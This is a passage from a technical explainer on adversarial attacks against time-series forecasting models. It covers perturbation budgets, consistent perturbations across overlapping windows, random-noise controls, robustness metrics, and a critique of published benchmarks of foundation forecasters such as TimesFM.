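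For a linear forecaster, an attack shifts the forecast most by changing the readings with the largest absolute weights. The overfitted forecaster from the earlier example has weights 7, −11 and 5. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, the attack can shift its forecast by up to 1.1 if it may change one reading, 1.8 if it may change two and 2.3 if it may change all three.

In a neural network, the best reading to change depends on which others change with it. There are more than $10^{37}$ ways to choose 64 readings out of 128, so practical attacks approximate the best choice. A method that Wu and colleagues published in 2022 first computes a perturbation for the whole window. It then masks time steps to estimate how much each one matters, and keeps only the changes at the most important steps.

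How much the limit on $r$ weakens an attack depends on the model. If a forecaster repeats the last reading, an attack that can change only one reading can shift the forecast as much as an attack that can change them all. If a forecaster averages a hundred readings equally, halving the number of altered readings halves the largest shift. Running the attack at several values of $r$ therefore shows how concentrated a model's sensitivity is, which a single run that can change every reading does not.

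### Perturbing other series

Many forecasters predict several series together, so an attack can leave the target series alone and alter the others. Liu, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Multivariate Time-Series Forecasting*, tested this on DeepVAR, a recurrent network that forecast ten series jointly. Their attack alters at most $\kappa$ of the other series and limits the change to any single reading.

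Finding exactly the best $\kappa$ series to change is intractable, so two attacks approximate the solution. The deterministic attack runs PGD on all the series, keeps the changes to the $\kappa$ series it changed most, and sets the rest to zero. The probabilistic attack learns a probability distribution over which series to change and by how much. The table gives the weighted quantile loss, an error measure for probabilistic forecasts.

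| Limit $\kappa$ | Electricity, deterministic | Electricity, probabilistic | Traffic, deterministic | Traffic, probabilistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.285 | 0.291 | 0.228 | 0.228 |
| 1 | 0.341 | 0.436 | 0.219 | 0.243 |
| 3 | 0.456 | 0.725 | 0.215 | 0.222 |
| 5 | 0.577 | 0.914 | 0.277 | 0.272 |
| 7 | 0.669 | 0.999 | 0.362 | 0.353 |

On the electricity data, changing one other series raised the loss by 20% under the deterministic attack, and changing five doubled it. The probabilistic attack raised the loss more on this data, but the comparison isn't quite fair because that attack meets the limit $\kappa$ only on average, so some of its draws change more series than the deterministic attack is allowed to.

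On the traffic data, the deterministic attack slightly lowered the loss when it could change only one or three series. This probably reflects a weakness in the attack rather than the model's robustness. PGD optimized the changes jointly, so the few kept to meet the limit may not be the ones that raise the loss most on their own.

An attacker also has to compute the perturbation on the joint model. When Liu and colleagues altered one series using a model that forecast that series alone, the loss on the target series rose from 0.288 to 0.322. The loss rose to 0.390 when they computed the change on the joint model instead.

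Attacks that change series other than the target could be unusually informative about overfitting. If a tester has good reason to believe that a series is unrelated to the target, changing it shouldn't change a good forecast, and a strong response suggests that the model has fitted an accidental correlation. Liu and colleagues didn't run this test because they were looking for damaging attacks.

### Setting the budget

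A budget of 5 could be trivial or enormous depending on its units. Multiplying $\epsilon$ by the variance of the input does not make budgets comparable, because variance has squared units. Suppose demand has a standard deviation of 5 gigawatts and $\epsilon$ is 0.1. The variance is 25, so the attack can change demand by 2.5 gigawatts, or half a standard deviation. In megawatts, the variance of the same series is 25 million, so the attack can change demand by 2.5 million megawatts, or 500 standard deviations, which is a thousand times as much.

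Standardising the series first (subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation) removes this problem, because the variance is then 1 in any units. The problem returns in a milder form if the tester computes the variance separately for each window. A quiet window with a standard deviation of 0.2 then gets a budget of 0.004, or 2% of its standard deviation, while a volatile window with a standard deviation of 2 gets 0.4, or 20%. Scaling by the standard deviation would give both windows the same relative budget.

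Other rules also differ more than they seem to. Suppose demand averages 30,000 megawatts, with a standard deviation of 5,000 and a range of 20,000 to 45,000. A reading of 35,000 could then move by the following amounts.

| Rule | Allowed change (megawatts) | In standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of the reading | 3,500 | 0.70 |
| 10% of the range | 2,500 | 0.50 |
| A quarter of a standard deviation | 1,250 | 0.25 |
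| 10% of the standardised reading | 500 | 0.10 |
| Error of a meter accurate to 0.5% | 175 | 0.04 |

Limiting a perturbation to a percentage of the reading works the same in megawatts and gigawatts, but the limit depends on where the scale puts zero. Under a 10% limit, a temperature of 0°C could not change at all, while the same temperature written as 32°F could change by 3.2 degrees. Standardising moves zero to the mean, so average readings become fixed and only unusual ones can change much. The 2026 study of unified perturbations limits each change to 10% of the value, and its errors on unperturbed data are those of standardised series. If the limit also applies to standardised values, the attacks were weaker than a reader would expect from a 10% limit.

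The standard deviation is easy to compute for any series, so it is the practical choice for comparing models across many data sets. However, it includes variation that is entirely predictable. Solar output, for example, has a large standard deviation because it falls to zero every night, and a budget based on it would let a tester add several megawatts at midnight. Enforcing physical limits helps a little. Miermont and colleagues, for instance, stopped their attack from pushing traffic below its minimum.

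Setting the budget from known measurement error gives it a clearer meaning. The instruments could then have recorded the altered window from the same events, so a good forecast should barely move. Goodfellow and colleagues made a similar argument about sensor precision for images. This scale doesn't suit every series, though. Share prices have almost no measurement error, and a figure for national demand may add up thousands of meters whose errors largely cancel. Real meters also tend to be wrong in the same direction for weeks, whereas an attack may switch direction every hour. A tester can avoid choosing between measurement error and standard deviation by reporting the forecast error under attack at several multiples of the standard deviation and stating where the measurement error falls among them.

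### Overlapping windows

Successive windows overlap, so an attack that perturbs each one separately may have to raise a reading in one window and lower the same reading in the next.

The earlier forecaster, with weights 3, −3 and 1 starting from the most recent reading, shows how this happens. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, an attack on one window can raise its forecast by 0.7 by raising the latest reading, lowering the one before it and raising the one before that. One step later, the reading that was latest has weight −3, so raising the next forecast by 0.7 would require lowering that reading instead. No single altered series can therefore raise both forecasts by 0.7.

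If an altered reading must have the same value in every window that contains it, the attack can't raise all the forecasts by 0.7. Changing one reading shifts three successive forecasts by 3, −3 and 1 times the change, and these shifts add up to the change itself, so over a long period the average forecast can rise by at most 0.1. But if the attack raises and lowers readings in turn, each forecast still moves by the full 0.7, alternately up and down. The consistency requirement therefore limits an attacker who wants a lasting bias more than one who wants any large error.

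*Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations for Time Series Forecasting* makes this consistency a constraint. The attack chooses one change $p_t$ for each time step $t$ and uses it in every window that contains the step:

$$\max_{p}\ \sum_n \mathcal{L}\big(f(\mathbf{x}_n + p_{n:n+L-1}),\, \mathbf{y}_n\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad |p_t| \le \epsilon\,|v_t|$$

Here $v_t$ is the original reading and $\mathbf{x}_n$ is the window that starts at step $n$. For each reading, the attack adds up the loss gradients from all the windows that contain it, up to 96 in the experiments, and moves the reading in the direction of the sum. It repeats this ten times, carrying over part of the earlier directions as momentum.

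The study compared this attack with older ones that optimise each window separately. To make the older attacks consistent, it randomly kept one of the conflicting values for each time step. For TimesNet on the traffic data, it measured the rise in mean squared error with a perturbation budget of 10% of each value.

| Attack | Separate changes in each window | One change per time step |
|---|---|---|
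| FGSM | 85.9% | 3.8% |
| PGD | 59.6% | 2.8% |
| FGSM with absolute error as the loss | 103.7% | 3.2% |
| Unified attack | – | 15.5% |

Most of the apparent damage from the separate attacks could not have come from any single altered series, at least with the changes those attacks had found. But picking values at random is a crude way to reconcile the changes, so the drop to 3% or 4% exaggerates how much consistency weakens the attacks. The fall from about 100% to 15.5% is a better guide. Across four networks, the unified attack raised the error by an average of 10.9% on electricity transformer data, 25.7% on electricity consumption and 9.5% on traffic. The best of the older attacks raised it by 6.4%, 8.4% and 3.1% after the random picking.

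PGD did less damage than FGSM in both columns, although it should be the stronger attack. The settings may explain this. All the iterative attacks took ten steps of a tenth of the budget, so PGD could move at most $\epsilon$ in total. It started from a random point between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$, so it often could not reach the edge of the budget. If the direction never changes, the average final change is only three quarters of FGSM's. The steps must add up to at least $2\epsilon$ to cross the whole range from any start.

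### Attacking a live forecaster

The unified attack alters a reading the same way in every window that contains it, and it chooses the alteration using the outcomes for all those windows. With 96 hours of input and a 96-hour horizon, the last of these outcomes comes 191 hours after the reading. A tester with historical data can look up these outcomes, and the result is useful as an estimate of the worst case. It overstates what an attacker or a run of bad luck could do to a system in operation, where the outcomes are not yet known.

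Miermont and colleagues designed their attack for the constraints of a live system, where the attacker can alter only the newest reading because the forecaster has already used the older ones. The attacker doesn't know the next traffic value, so at each step a separate model predicts it. The attacker then queries the target model with the newest reading unchanged, raised by $\epsilon$ and lowered by $\epsilon$, and keeps the version that gives the highest loss against the predicted value.

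The networks read six values and forecast one step ahead. With $\epsilon$ at 10% of the traffic peak, this attack multiplied the loss on the Milan data by 2.4. An attacker who knew the true next value would have multiplied it by 3.1, so assuming that the attacker knows the future overstated the damage. The gap may be larger in practice, because the study simulated the separate model by adding random noise to the true future values, and a real model would also make systematic errors. Once the attack stopped, its effect faded over the next six forecasts as the altered readings left the input window.

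Timing also matters when an attacker can act only occasionally. Kirman Tokgoz, Gungor and colleagues (2026), in *INTARG*, attacked a small convolutional network that forecast household electricity use one minute ahead. The attacker has full access to the model but sees only recent data, and acts at fewer than 10% of time steps. It acts when the model's prediction interval, the range that should contain the next value with a stated probability, is wider than about 90% of recent intervals. The root mean squared error at the attacked steps was up to 2.17 times that of an attack without this selection on one data set, and up to 2.42 times on another.

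These ratios probably overstate the benefit of good timing. *INTARG* describes wide intervals as a sign of confidence, but a wide interval normally means that the model is uncertain. The attack therefore picks moments when the forecast would probably have been poor anyway, and the study gives no clean error for those moments. On the first data set, tripling the FGSM budget from 0.05 to 0.15 raised the selective attack's error only from 0.253 to 0.297, while the non-selective attack's error doubled from 0.117 to 0.237. Because the selective attack's error depends so little on the budget, most of it may have been there before the attack.

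### Slow and fast perturbations

The alternating perturbation in the three-weight example is the fastest oscillation a series can contain, and a constant shift of every reading is the slowest. The four linear forecasters from the earlier example multiply these two patterns by very different factors.

| $c$ | Weights | Constant shift | Alternating shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 1.5, 0, −0.5 | 1 | 1 |
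| 0 | 2, −1, 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 1 | 3, −3, 1 | 1 | 7 |
| 5 | 7, −11, 5 | 1 | 23 |

Any perturbation is a sum of oscillations, each with a frequency, a magnitude and a phase (its position in the cycle), so an attack can search over these values instead of over individual readings. A test that used only low-frequency perturbations would show no difference between stable and overfitted models.

This is especially useful when the attacker can't access the model's gradients. An attacker can estimate a gradient by sending randomly altered inputs to the model and averaging the alterations, with more weight on those that raised the loss. If the window has hundreds of readings, a few hundred queries give a very noisy estimate. *TSFAdv* (2026) describes an attack that measures how sensitive forecasters are to changes in magnitude and phase, and uses the results to guide this search. In tests on seven model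 architectures, with 200 queries per attack, it reports median improvements of 39% in a measure of how far the forecast's shape changes and 26% in a measure of errors in its slope. These figures appear to compare attacks with each other, so they reflect a more efficient search rather than a 39% rise in forecast error.

Frequency information adds less when gradients are available. Feng and colleagues included a frequency term in the objective of their targeted attack. On one of the transformer data sets, PGD brought PatchTST's forecast to an average distance of 0.262 from the target. Direct optimisation brought it to 0.210 without the frequency term and 0.198 with it.

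### Random perturbations as a control

Any change to the input is likely to raise the error somewhat, so the tester needs to compare the attack with a random perturbation of the same size, applied to the same windows, to see whether the direction of the change mattered. If both raise the error by similar amounts, the forecaster is sensitive to ordinary noise. If only the attack raises it substantially, the increase depends on a particular pattern that noise will rarely produce.

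The control has to match more than the attack's budget. FGSM moves every reading by the full $\epsilon$, whereas random noise drawn uniformly between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$ moves readings by only half as much on average. A fairer control moves each reading by the full $\epsilon$ in a random direction. It should also alter the same time steps and series, obey the same physical limits and, if the attack is consistent across windows, use one random change per time step. For *INTARG*, a matched control would have perturbed the selected steps in random directions, separating the effect of the attack from how hard those steps are to forecast.

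Miermont and colleagues ran a control of this kind, with changes of fixed size in random directions. Their attack raised the loss more than the control did on both data sets. But when they trained models on perturbed Milan data and tested them on clean data, random changes of 0.20 raised the loss by 0.25, while changes from the attack raised it by 0.02. Networks can apparently learn to compensate for a regular distortion more easily than for noise.

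The ratio between the two results can mislead when reported alone. In the three-weight family, the worst shift is about 1.6 times the typical random one for the overfitted forecaster with $c = 5$ and 1.3 times for $c = -0.5$. These ratios are fairly close, although the overfitted forecaster responds about ten times as strongly to both kinds of change.

A single random draw is not enough, since its effect may be unusually large or small. Repeating the control a few hundred times gives a range for judging the attack, even when its effect is small, like the 4% and 6% falls in loss that Liu and colleagues found on the traffic data. If an attack does no more damage than the worst of these draws, the forecaster may have no especially weak direction, or it may have one that the attack failed to find.

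## How the response is measured

An attack produces a separate error for every window, budget and random start. Testers usually combine these errors into one score, and which of two models looks more stable can depend on the score they choose. They also need errors on the training windows to judge whether either model is overfitted, but most scores leave those errors out.

### Relative error deviation

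The relative error deviation (RED) is the rise in error under attack as a share of the clean error:

$$\text{RED} = \frac{E_{\text{attacked}} - E_{\text{clean}}}{E_{\text{clean}}}$$

A score of 0 means the attack left the error unchanged, and 1 means the error doubled. Zhang and colleagues introduced the measure for their tests of foundation models and mainly applied it to the normalised mean absolute error, which divides the total absolute error by the total absolute size of the outcomes. They add a small constant to the denominator so that the score stays finite when the clean error is zero. For targeted attacks, they measure both errors from the attacker's target and reverse the sign of the numerator. A forecast that matches the target exactly then scores about 1, whereas untargeted scores have no upper limit, so targeted and untargeted scores are not comparable.

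For untargeted attacks, the paper is inconsistent about which series it measures errors against. The pseudocode in its appendix uses the model's own clean forecast both to guide the attack and to compute the deviation. The clean error would then be zero for every model, so no deviation could be negative. But the appendix also reports a deviation of −0.01 for UniTS on a series of US births. The reported deviations must therefore compare forecasts with observed values, as the paper does when it measures accuracy, and use the clean forecast only to guide the attack, though the paper never states this explicitly. A deviation can then be negative because pushing a forecast away from its original position sometimes moves it closer to the observed values.

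Dividing the added error by the clean error penalises accurate models. Suppose an attack adds 0.05 to the errors of two forecasters whose clean errors are 0.02 and 0.10. Their deviations are 2.5 and 0.5, although the more accurate model's error under attack is still less than half the other's (0.07 against 0.15). On the US births data, a black-box attack gave TimesFM a higher deviation than TabPFN-TS (3.16 against 2.50), but TimesFM's error under attack, calculated from its clean error, was only about 0.08, compared with about 0.35 for TabPFN-TS. Zhang and colleagues warn of this effect and also plot absolute errors. They suggest that it may also explain why short-range forecasts mostly looked more vulnerable than long-range ones, which have larger clean errors.

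Averaging the ratios window by window makes the problem worse. If two windows have clean errors of 0.01 and 0.63, and an attack adds 0.09 to each, the average error rises from 0.32 to 0.41, a deviation of 0.28. But the windows' separate deviations are 9 and 0.14, which average 4.6. Nearly all of that comes from the window that the model happened to forecast almost perfectly. The deviation also depends on the error measure. An attack that doubles the root mean squared error quadruples the mean squared error, so the same result gives a deviation of 1 with the first measure and 3 with the second.

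Another way to handle unequal accuracy is to compare models only where their clean accuracy is similar. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Hydrological Models* (2026) does this for two models of river flow by grouping catchments according to clean skill. Even then, catchments with poor clean skill tended to lose more on one skill score, while their squared error rose least.

### Error at different budgets

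A deviation at one budget is a single point on a curve. For a linear forecaster, the worst absolute error on a window is

$$E(\epsilon) = |y - w\cdot x| + \epsilon\|w\|_1$$

This is a straight line that starts at the clean error, and its slope is the sum of the absolute weights. Two such lines cross whenever the more accurate forecaster also has the larger sum. Suppose the earlier three-weight forecasters with $c = 5$ and $c = -0.5$ had clean errors of 0.10 and 0.31 on some series. Their absolute weights sum to 23 and 2, so the lines cross at a budget of 0.01. A tester would prefer $c = 5$ at a budget of 0.005 but $c = -0.5$ at 0.02.

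The error curves of image classifiers often cross as the perturbation budget grows. *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert, 2020) tested several training methods on CIFAR-10. When each pixel value could change by 1/255, adversarial training had an error of 38%, against 43% for training with a "robust loss". At 8/255, adversarial training had the higher error, 92% against 73%. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) ranked 20 CIFAR-10 classifiers at a range of Euclidean budgets, and 17 of them moved by at least five places. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) found that the order of two models could also change with the number of attack iterations.

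*Adversarial Robustness Curves* (2019) proposed reporting the whole curve for this reason, but the practice spread slowly. Risse and colleagues checked 22 conference papers on adversarial robustness from 2019 and 2020 and found that 12 gave results for a single budget.

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) advises extending a classifier's curve until every attack succeeds, which also checks that the attack works. Forecast error has no such end point because it can keep growing. A tester can instead check that the error never falls as the budget grows, since a larger budget allows every smaller perturbation. If the curve dips, the attack has missed a perturbation that it found at a smaller budget. For each window, the tester should keep the worst perturbation found so far, across all budgets up to the current one and all attacks tried. More searching can then only raise the measured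 error, so a high error after a brief search is already evidence against the model, but a low error may only mean that the search was weak.

The slope of the curve is a convenient summary when the curve is nearly straight. The hydrological study fits a line to the change in performance at budgets from 0 to 0.5 and recommends the slope only where $R^2$, the share of the variation that the line explains, is high. But a high $R^2$ is weak evidence that the curve is straight. Over eleven evenly spaced budgets starting at zero, a rise proportional to $\epsilon^2$ still gives an $R^2$ of 0.93, although there is almost no damage at small budgets. Squared error curves this way even for a linear forecaster, so absolute error is better for measuring a slope.

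For curves that bend, the study uses average performance over a range of budgets. With error as the measure of performance, this is

$$\bar{E} = \frac{1}{\epsilon_{\max} - \epsilon_{\min}}\int_{\epsilon_{\min}}^{\epsilon_{\max}} E(\epsilon)\,d\epsilon$$

If error changes linearly with perturbation size, the average error over the range equals the error at its midpoint, so a single test there gives the same information. The average also includes the error on unperturbed inputs, so a model can score well because it is accurate rather than stable. Subtracting that error leaves the average increase due to the perturbations.

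An average can hide the budgets at which a model fails, as Scionis and colleagues point out for their area measure. For example, one forecaster's error might rise steadily from 0.3 to 0.9 as the budget goes from 0 to 0.5, while another's stays at 0.3 until the budget reaches 0.25 and then jumps to 0.9. Both average 0.6. If the meters are accurate to within 0.05, the second forecaster is the safer choice, because meter errors that small do not raise its error.

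A sudden bend in the response curve may mean that a model has overfitted to the largest perturbation allowed in training. Risse and colleagues found bends near that limit in classifiers of handwritten digits and clothing, and suggested this explanation. A forecaster trained to resist changes of up to 0.1 therefore also needs testing at 0.15 and 0.2.

### Four errors

The tester can compute all these summaries from held-out windows alone, but needs the clean and attacked errors on both training and held-out windows to identify overfitting. The following invented figures show why.

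| Forecaster | Clean, training | Clean, held-out | Attacked, training | Attacked, held-out | Held-out relative deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Overfitted to the training data | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 1.10 | 1.44 |
| Accurate but brittle | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 2.27 |
| Robustly overfitted | 0.31 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.75 | 1.08 |
| Constant forecast | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 |

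Held-out relative deviation ranks the constant forecast first, although its clean error is two and a half times that of the stable model. The hydrological study gives a similar example of a model that always predicts zero streamflow, which would be perfectly robust but useless. A high deviation does not identify the overfitted model either, because the accurate but brittle model has a higher deviation.

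The clean errors identify the overfitted model, whose clean error rises by 0.35 from training to held-out windows, while no other model's rises by more than 0.05. The brittle model's error more than triples under attack on both sets of windows, so there is no sign that it has fitted chance patterns in the training data. The robustly overfitted model has similar clean errors on the two sets and resists the attack well on training windows, but its attacked error is about twice as high on held-out windows as on training windows.

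A tester needs all four errors. If either clean error were missing, the tester could not distinguish the overfitted model from the robustly overfitted one, because both have a much higher attacked error on held-out windows than on training windows. The robustly overfitted model would look like a milder case of brittleness without the attacked error on training windows, and it would look stable without the attacked error on held-out windows.

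Relative deviations are a poor way to compare training and held-out windows. The attack adds 0.50 to the overfitted model's error on training windows and 0.65 on held-out windows. Its relative deviation is nevertheless 5.0 on training windows and 1.44 on held-out windows, only because its clean training error is so small. The absolute rise on held-out windows minus the absolute rise on training windows is more useful. This difference is 0.15 for the overfitted model, 0.34 for the robustly overfitted one and at most 0.01 for the others.

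The attack must be equally strong on both sets, so it needs the same number of steps and restarts and a budget in the same units. If the tester scales the budget by each period's standard deviation, a more volatile held-out period gets a larger budget, and even a model that is not overfitted will show a larger rise there.

The four final errors are also not enough to confirm two of these labels. Robust overfitting develops during training, so to confirm it the tester needs attacked errors from copies of the model saved at several stages. A large clean gap does not necessarily mean poor forecasts, because the overfitting may be benign.

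### Forecasts that are probability distributions

Many forecasters predict a whole distribution instead of a single value, and an attack may change its spread without moving its centre. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) detects both changes:

$$\text{CRPS}(F, y) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \big(F(z) - \mathbb{1}\{y \le z\}\big)^2\,dz$$

Here $F(z)$ is the forecast probability that the outcome $y$ will be at most $z$, and the indicator is 1 if $y \le z$ and 0 otherwise. Lower scores are better, and for a single-valued forecast the CRPS equals the absolute error.

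A normal distribution centred exactly on the outcome with a standard deviation of 1 has a CRPS of 0.23. If an attack widens the standard deviation to 3 without moving the centre, the absolute error of the median stays at zero but the CRPS triples to 0.70.

A forecaster that is always too uncertain can look stable on this score. If an attack moves the centre of each distribution by 2, the narrow forecast's CRPS rises from 0.23 to 1.45 and the wide forecast's rises from 0.70 to 1.21, giving relative deviations of 5.2 and 0.7. Checking how often outcomes fall inside the 90% prediction intervals helps interpret such results, because a forecaster whose intervals are too wide will cover more than 90% of outcomes even before the attack.

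Liu and colleagues instead used a weighted quantile loss, which scores selected quantiles. For the 90% quantile, the loss increases by 0.9 for each unit by which the outcome exceeds the forecast and by 0.1 for each unit by which it falls short. A tester who cares mainly about shortages can therefore look at the high quantiles separately.

The attack must also target a suitable statistic of the forecast. *Adversarial Attacks on Probabilistic Autoregressive Forecasting Models* (2020) describes attacks that push the expected value of a chosen statistic towards a set value. *Robust Probabilistic Time Series Forecasting* (2022) gives option prices as an example of such a statistic in stock forecasting. An attack on the mean may leave the spread nearly unchanged, so a small rise in CRPS under that attack does not show that the whole distribution is stable.

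Zhang and colleagues repeated their comparison with CRPS and found that the models ranked in largely the same order. Part of this agreement was automatic because TimeMoE and UniTS predict single values, and their relative deviations were identical to two decimal places under both measures. Zhang and colleagues estimated CRPS from 100 samples per forecast. With so few samples, using the same random draws for the clean and attacked forecasts would keep sampling noise from being mistaken for a small effect of the attack.

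### Adversarial and random damage

To express how much the direction of a perturbation matters, a tester can divide the rise in error under attack by the rise under matched random perturbations:

$$\frac{E_{\text{attacked}} - E_{\text{clean}}}{E_{\text{random}} - E_{\text{clean}}}$$

The ratio can be misleading because random changes often improve a forecast. Suppose a forecast is too low by 0.5, an attack lowers it by another 0.2, and random perturbations raise or lower it by 0.1 with equal probability. The attack adds 0.2 to the absolute error. The random perturbations add nothing on average, so the ratio is infinite. With squared error, the attack adds 0.24 and the random perturbations add 0.01 on average, giving a ratio of 24, although the attack moved the forecast only twice as far as the random perturbations did.

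Comparing how far the forecast moves avoids this problem and gives a ratio of 2 in the example. The hydrological study measured the change in predicted flow, rather than in error, for 100 random directions on one catchment. For a linear forecaster, the ratio is $\|w\|_1/\|w\|_2$, as in the earlier example of 115 and 24 megawatts, and it is largest when the readings' weights all have the same absolute value. A high ratio can therefore come from sensible averaging over many readings, so it does not measure overfitting either.

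### Splits by time and repeated training

A forecaster's held-out data should come from a later period than its training data, because people use forecasters to predict what happens after the training period. The hydrological study, for instance, chose its neural network's settings by training the network on data from 1981 to 2000 and checking it on data from 2001 to 2010. It then retrained the network on both periods and tested it on data from 2011 to 2020. The tester should also leave a gap between the training and held-out periods so that no reading appears in both a training window and a held-out window.

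The tester can also hold out some weeks within the training period, with gaps on both sides, before training the model. This helps separate overfitting from a change in the series, such as the spread of heat pumps. The overfitted model in the table has a clean error of 0.10 on training windows and 0.45 on the later period. If its clean error on the held-out weeks is also about 0.45, overfitting is the likely cause. If it is close to 0.10, the series has probably changed. The same comparison works for attacked errors.

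Repeating the training with different random seeds shows how much the results depend on chance. Two runs can have nearly the same clean error but quite different attacked errors. If the attacked error varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.05, the average of five runs has a standard error of about 0.02, and a difference of 0.03 between two training methods would be unconvincing. A released foundation model usually has only one set of weights to test, so the result applies to that model and cannot support a general claim about its architecture or training method.

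For each window, the tester should keep the worst result over all random starts of the attack, because the attack is meant to find the worst case. Averaging suits training seeds, where the aim is to estimate what a training method typically produces. Every model must get the same number of starts, since extra starts can only raise the attacked error.

### Intervals for dependent windows

Six months of hourly data contain about 4,380 windows, but they provide far less independent evidence than that number suggests. Neighbouring windows share most of their readings, and a cold spell can spoil forecasts for days. If the correlation between errors $k$ hours apart is $\rho^k$, the effective number of windows for estimating an average error is roughly

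$$n_{\text{eff}} = n\,\frac{1-\rho}{1+\rho}$$

With $\rho = 0.95$, the 4,380 windows are equivalent to about 112 independent ones. A standard error that ignores the dependence would be about six times too small.

A block bootstrap accounts for this dependence. The tester divides the held-out period into weeks, draws 26 of them at random with replacement, and recalculates the clean error, the attacked error and any score based on them. The tester repeats this 2,000 times and uses the middle 95% of the scores as an approximate interval. For the four-error comparison, the tester resamples the training and held-out periods separately.

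Each draw should use the same weeks for the clean and attacked errors. Weeks that are hard to forecast tend to raise both, so subtracting one from the other cancels much of the variation. When several series share weather or holidays, each draw should also use the same weeks for every series. Otherwise, a storm that spoils the forecasts for a hundred river catchments would count as a hundred separate events.

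The blocks must be longer than the window and horizon combined, and long enough to contain most of the dependence. But longer blocks leave fewer to draw from, and with only six or seven monthly blocks the interval is unreliable. No resampling method can supply conditions that the data lack, so if the held-out period runs from April to September, the interval does not account for winter conditions.

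### Why no universal threshold follows

It would be convenient to call a forecaster overfitted whenever its relative deviation exceeded some fixed value. But for a linear forecaster, the deviation in absolute error on one window is

$$\text{RED} = \frac{\epsilon\|w\|_1}{|y - w\cdot x|}$$

Doubling the budget doubles the deviation, which also depends on how noisy the series is. With $c = -0.5$ and a budget of 0.1, the three-weight forecaster's worst shift is 0.2. If its clean error is 0.1 on a quiet series and 0.4 on a noisy one, the same weights give deviations of 2.0 and 0.5.

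A threshold on the difference between the training and held-out rises in error would avoid dividing by the clean error, but it would still depend on the budget, the strength of the attack and any change in the series between the two periods. According to the hydrological study, there is also no single correct level of robustness, because it depends on what the model is for. A grid operator may be able to set a limit in megawatts from its reserve capacity. A forecaster that exceeded this limit would be unsafe to use, whether or not it was overfitted.

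A tester can get a more useful standard by training reference models on the same series. These could include a simple forecaster with few parameters and several versions of the candidate, deliberately overfitted by training too long on a small share of the windows. Running the same attack on all of them shows how large the differences between the four errors become when overfitting is known to be present, and how much those differences vary between training runs. If the candidate's errors fall within the range of the overfitted models and well outside that of the simple one, that is reasonable evidence of overfitting on that series at that budget. A different series or budget would need new reference results.

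## What comparisons of forecasting models have found

Several studies have applied the same input changes to many forecasting models and compared the results. None compares errors on training windows with errors on held-out windows, so they can show that a model is brittle but not that it is overfitted. The measured brittleness also sometimes depends on how a study built its perturbations or calculated its scores.

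### Six foundation models under attack

Zhang and colleagues tested six pretrained forecasters on eight public data sets, covering road traffic, cloud computing, electricity use, electrical transformers, retail sales, weather, solar power and births. They used the released models with frozen parameters. Each model read 128 time steps and forecast between 8 and 48 steps ahead.

Zhang and colleagues ran every attack at sixteen settings and averaged the results. The settings combined four values of the maximum change $\epsilon$ (0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1) with four limits on which readings the attack could alter (the last 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%). Four of the models supply the gradients that PGD needs. Chronos and TabPFN-TS do not, because they sort readings into discrete bins, so the team also ran SimBA, a black-box attack, on all six. SimBA adds a small pattern to the window and keeps it if the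 damage grows. Otherwise it tries the same pattern with the opposite sign.

The table gives the lowest and highest relative error deviation (the rise in error as a share of the clean error) across the eight data sets.

| Model | PGD | SimBA |
|---|---|---|
| TimesFM | 14.59 to 48.79 | 0.96 to 3.99 |
| TimeMoE | 0.04 to 0.81 | 0.37 to 1.60 |
| UniTS | 0.06 to 1.46 | −0.01 to 0.23 |
| Moirai | 0.31 to 1.63 | 0.06 to 0.72 |
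| Chronos | – | 0.05 to 1.11 |
| TabPFN-TS | – | 0.52 to 2.50 |

TimesFM was far more sensitive to PGD than the other three. On the sales data, its normalised mean absolute error was 0.80 before the attack, and a deviation of 45 implies an error of roughly 37 afterwards. Forecasting zero every time would give an error of exactly 1. The failure is severe, but an operator would probably notice a forecast that missed by 37 times the usual level of sales.

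The perturbations were also not very small. Zhang and colleagues multiplied $\epsilon$ by the variance of each window. If the windows were standardised, the average limit was 0.625 standard deviations, about 18 times the meter error in the earlier demand example. If they were not, the limit depended on the units of each series. The limits were the same for every model on a given data set, so it is reasonable to compare models within a data set but not to compare results across data sets. Some samples were also small. The births data consist of one series with at most 36 test windows, and the deviations were reported without intervals.

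Zhang and colleagues also tried to steer forecasts towards chosen targets, for example by flipping or doubling the forecasts or adding a steady drift. PGD closed between 58% and 80% of the distance from TimesFM's original forecast to these targets. Targets that changed only part of the forecast were harder to reach. Attacks on UniTS scored as low as −6.2, meaning that the forecast ended about seven times as far from the target as it began. Zhang and colleagues suggest this is because the models smooth over local changes. But an attack with any budget can score 0 by leaving the input unchanged, so a score of −6.2 mostly reflects a failed attack and is weak evidence about whether UniTS would resist a better one.

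### Accuracy and the suggested causes

Zhang and colleagues report that the more accurate models were often more vulnerable, but two of the six models are large exceptions. UniTS had a clean error within 0.03 of TimesFM's on six of the eight data sets, yet PGD raised its error by a much smaller share on all of them. TabPFN-TS had the highest or joint highest clean root mean squared error on six data sets, yet only TimesFM had higher deviations under SimBA. The study therefore gives little support for a general trade-off between accuracy and robustness.

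The clean errors for Moirai and TabPFN-TS look wrong. For both models, the normalised mean absolute error equals the normalised root mean squared error on every data set. This would require all the errors in a forecast to be the same size, so one column is probably a copy of the other. On the cloud-computing data set, at least three of the models had clean errors above 1, which is worse than forecasting zero. A low deviation there doesn't show that these models are stable, because they were inaccurate even without perturbation.

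The paper attributes the robustness of UniTS to multi-task pretraining, which trains one model on several kinds of time-series problem. It also suggests that TabPFN-TS may do badly because its underlying model was not originally trained to forecast. Both explanations are plausible, but the comparison doesn't rule out others. UniTS and TimesFM also differ in architecture, size, training data and whether they produce the forecast all at once or step by step, and any of these differences could explain the gap in robustness. Testing the effect of multi-task pretraining would require training the same architecture on the same series with and without the extra tasks, then attacking both versions.

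### Context length, model size and recent readings

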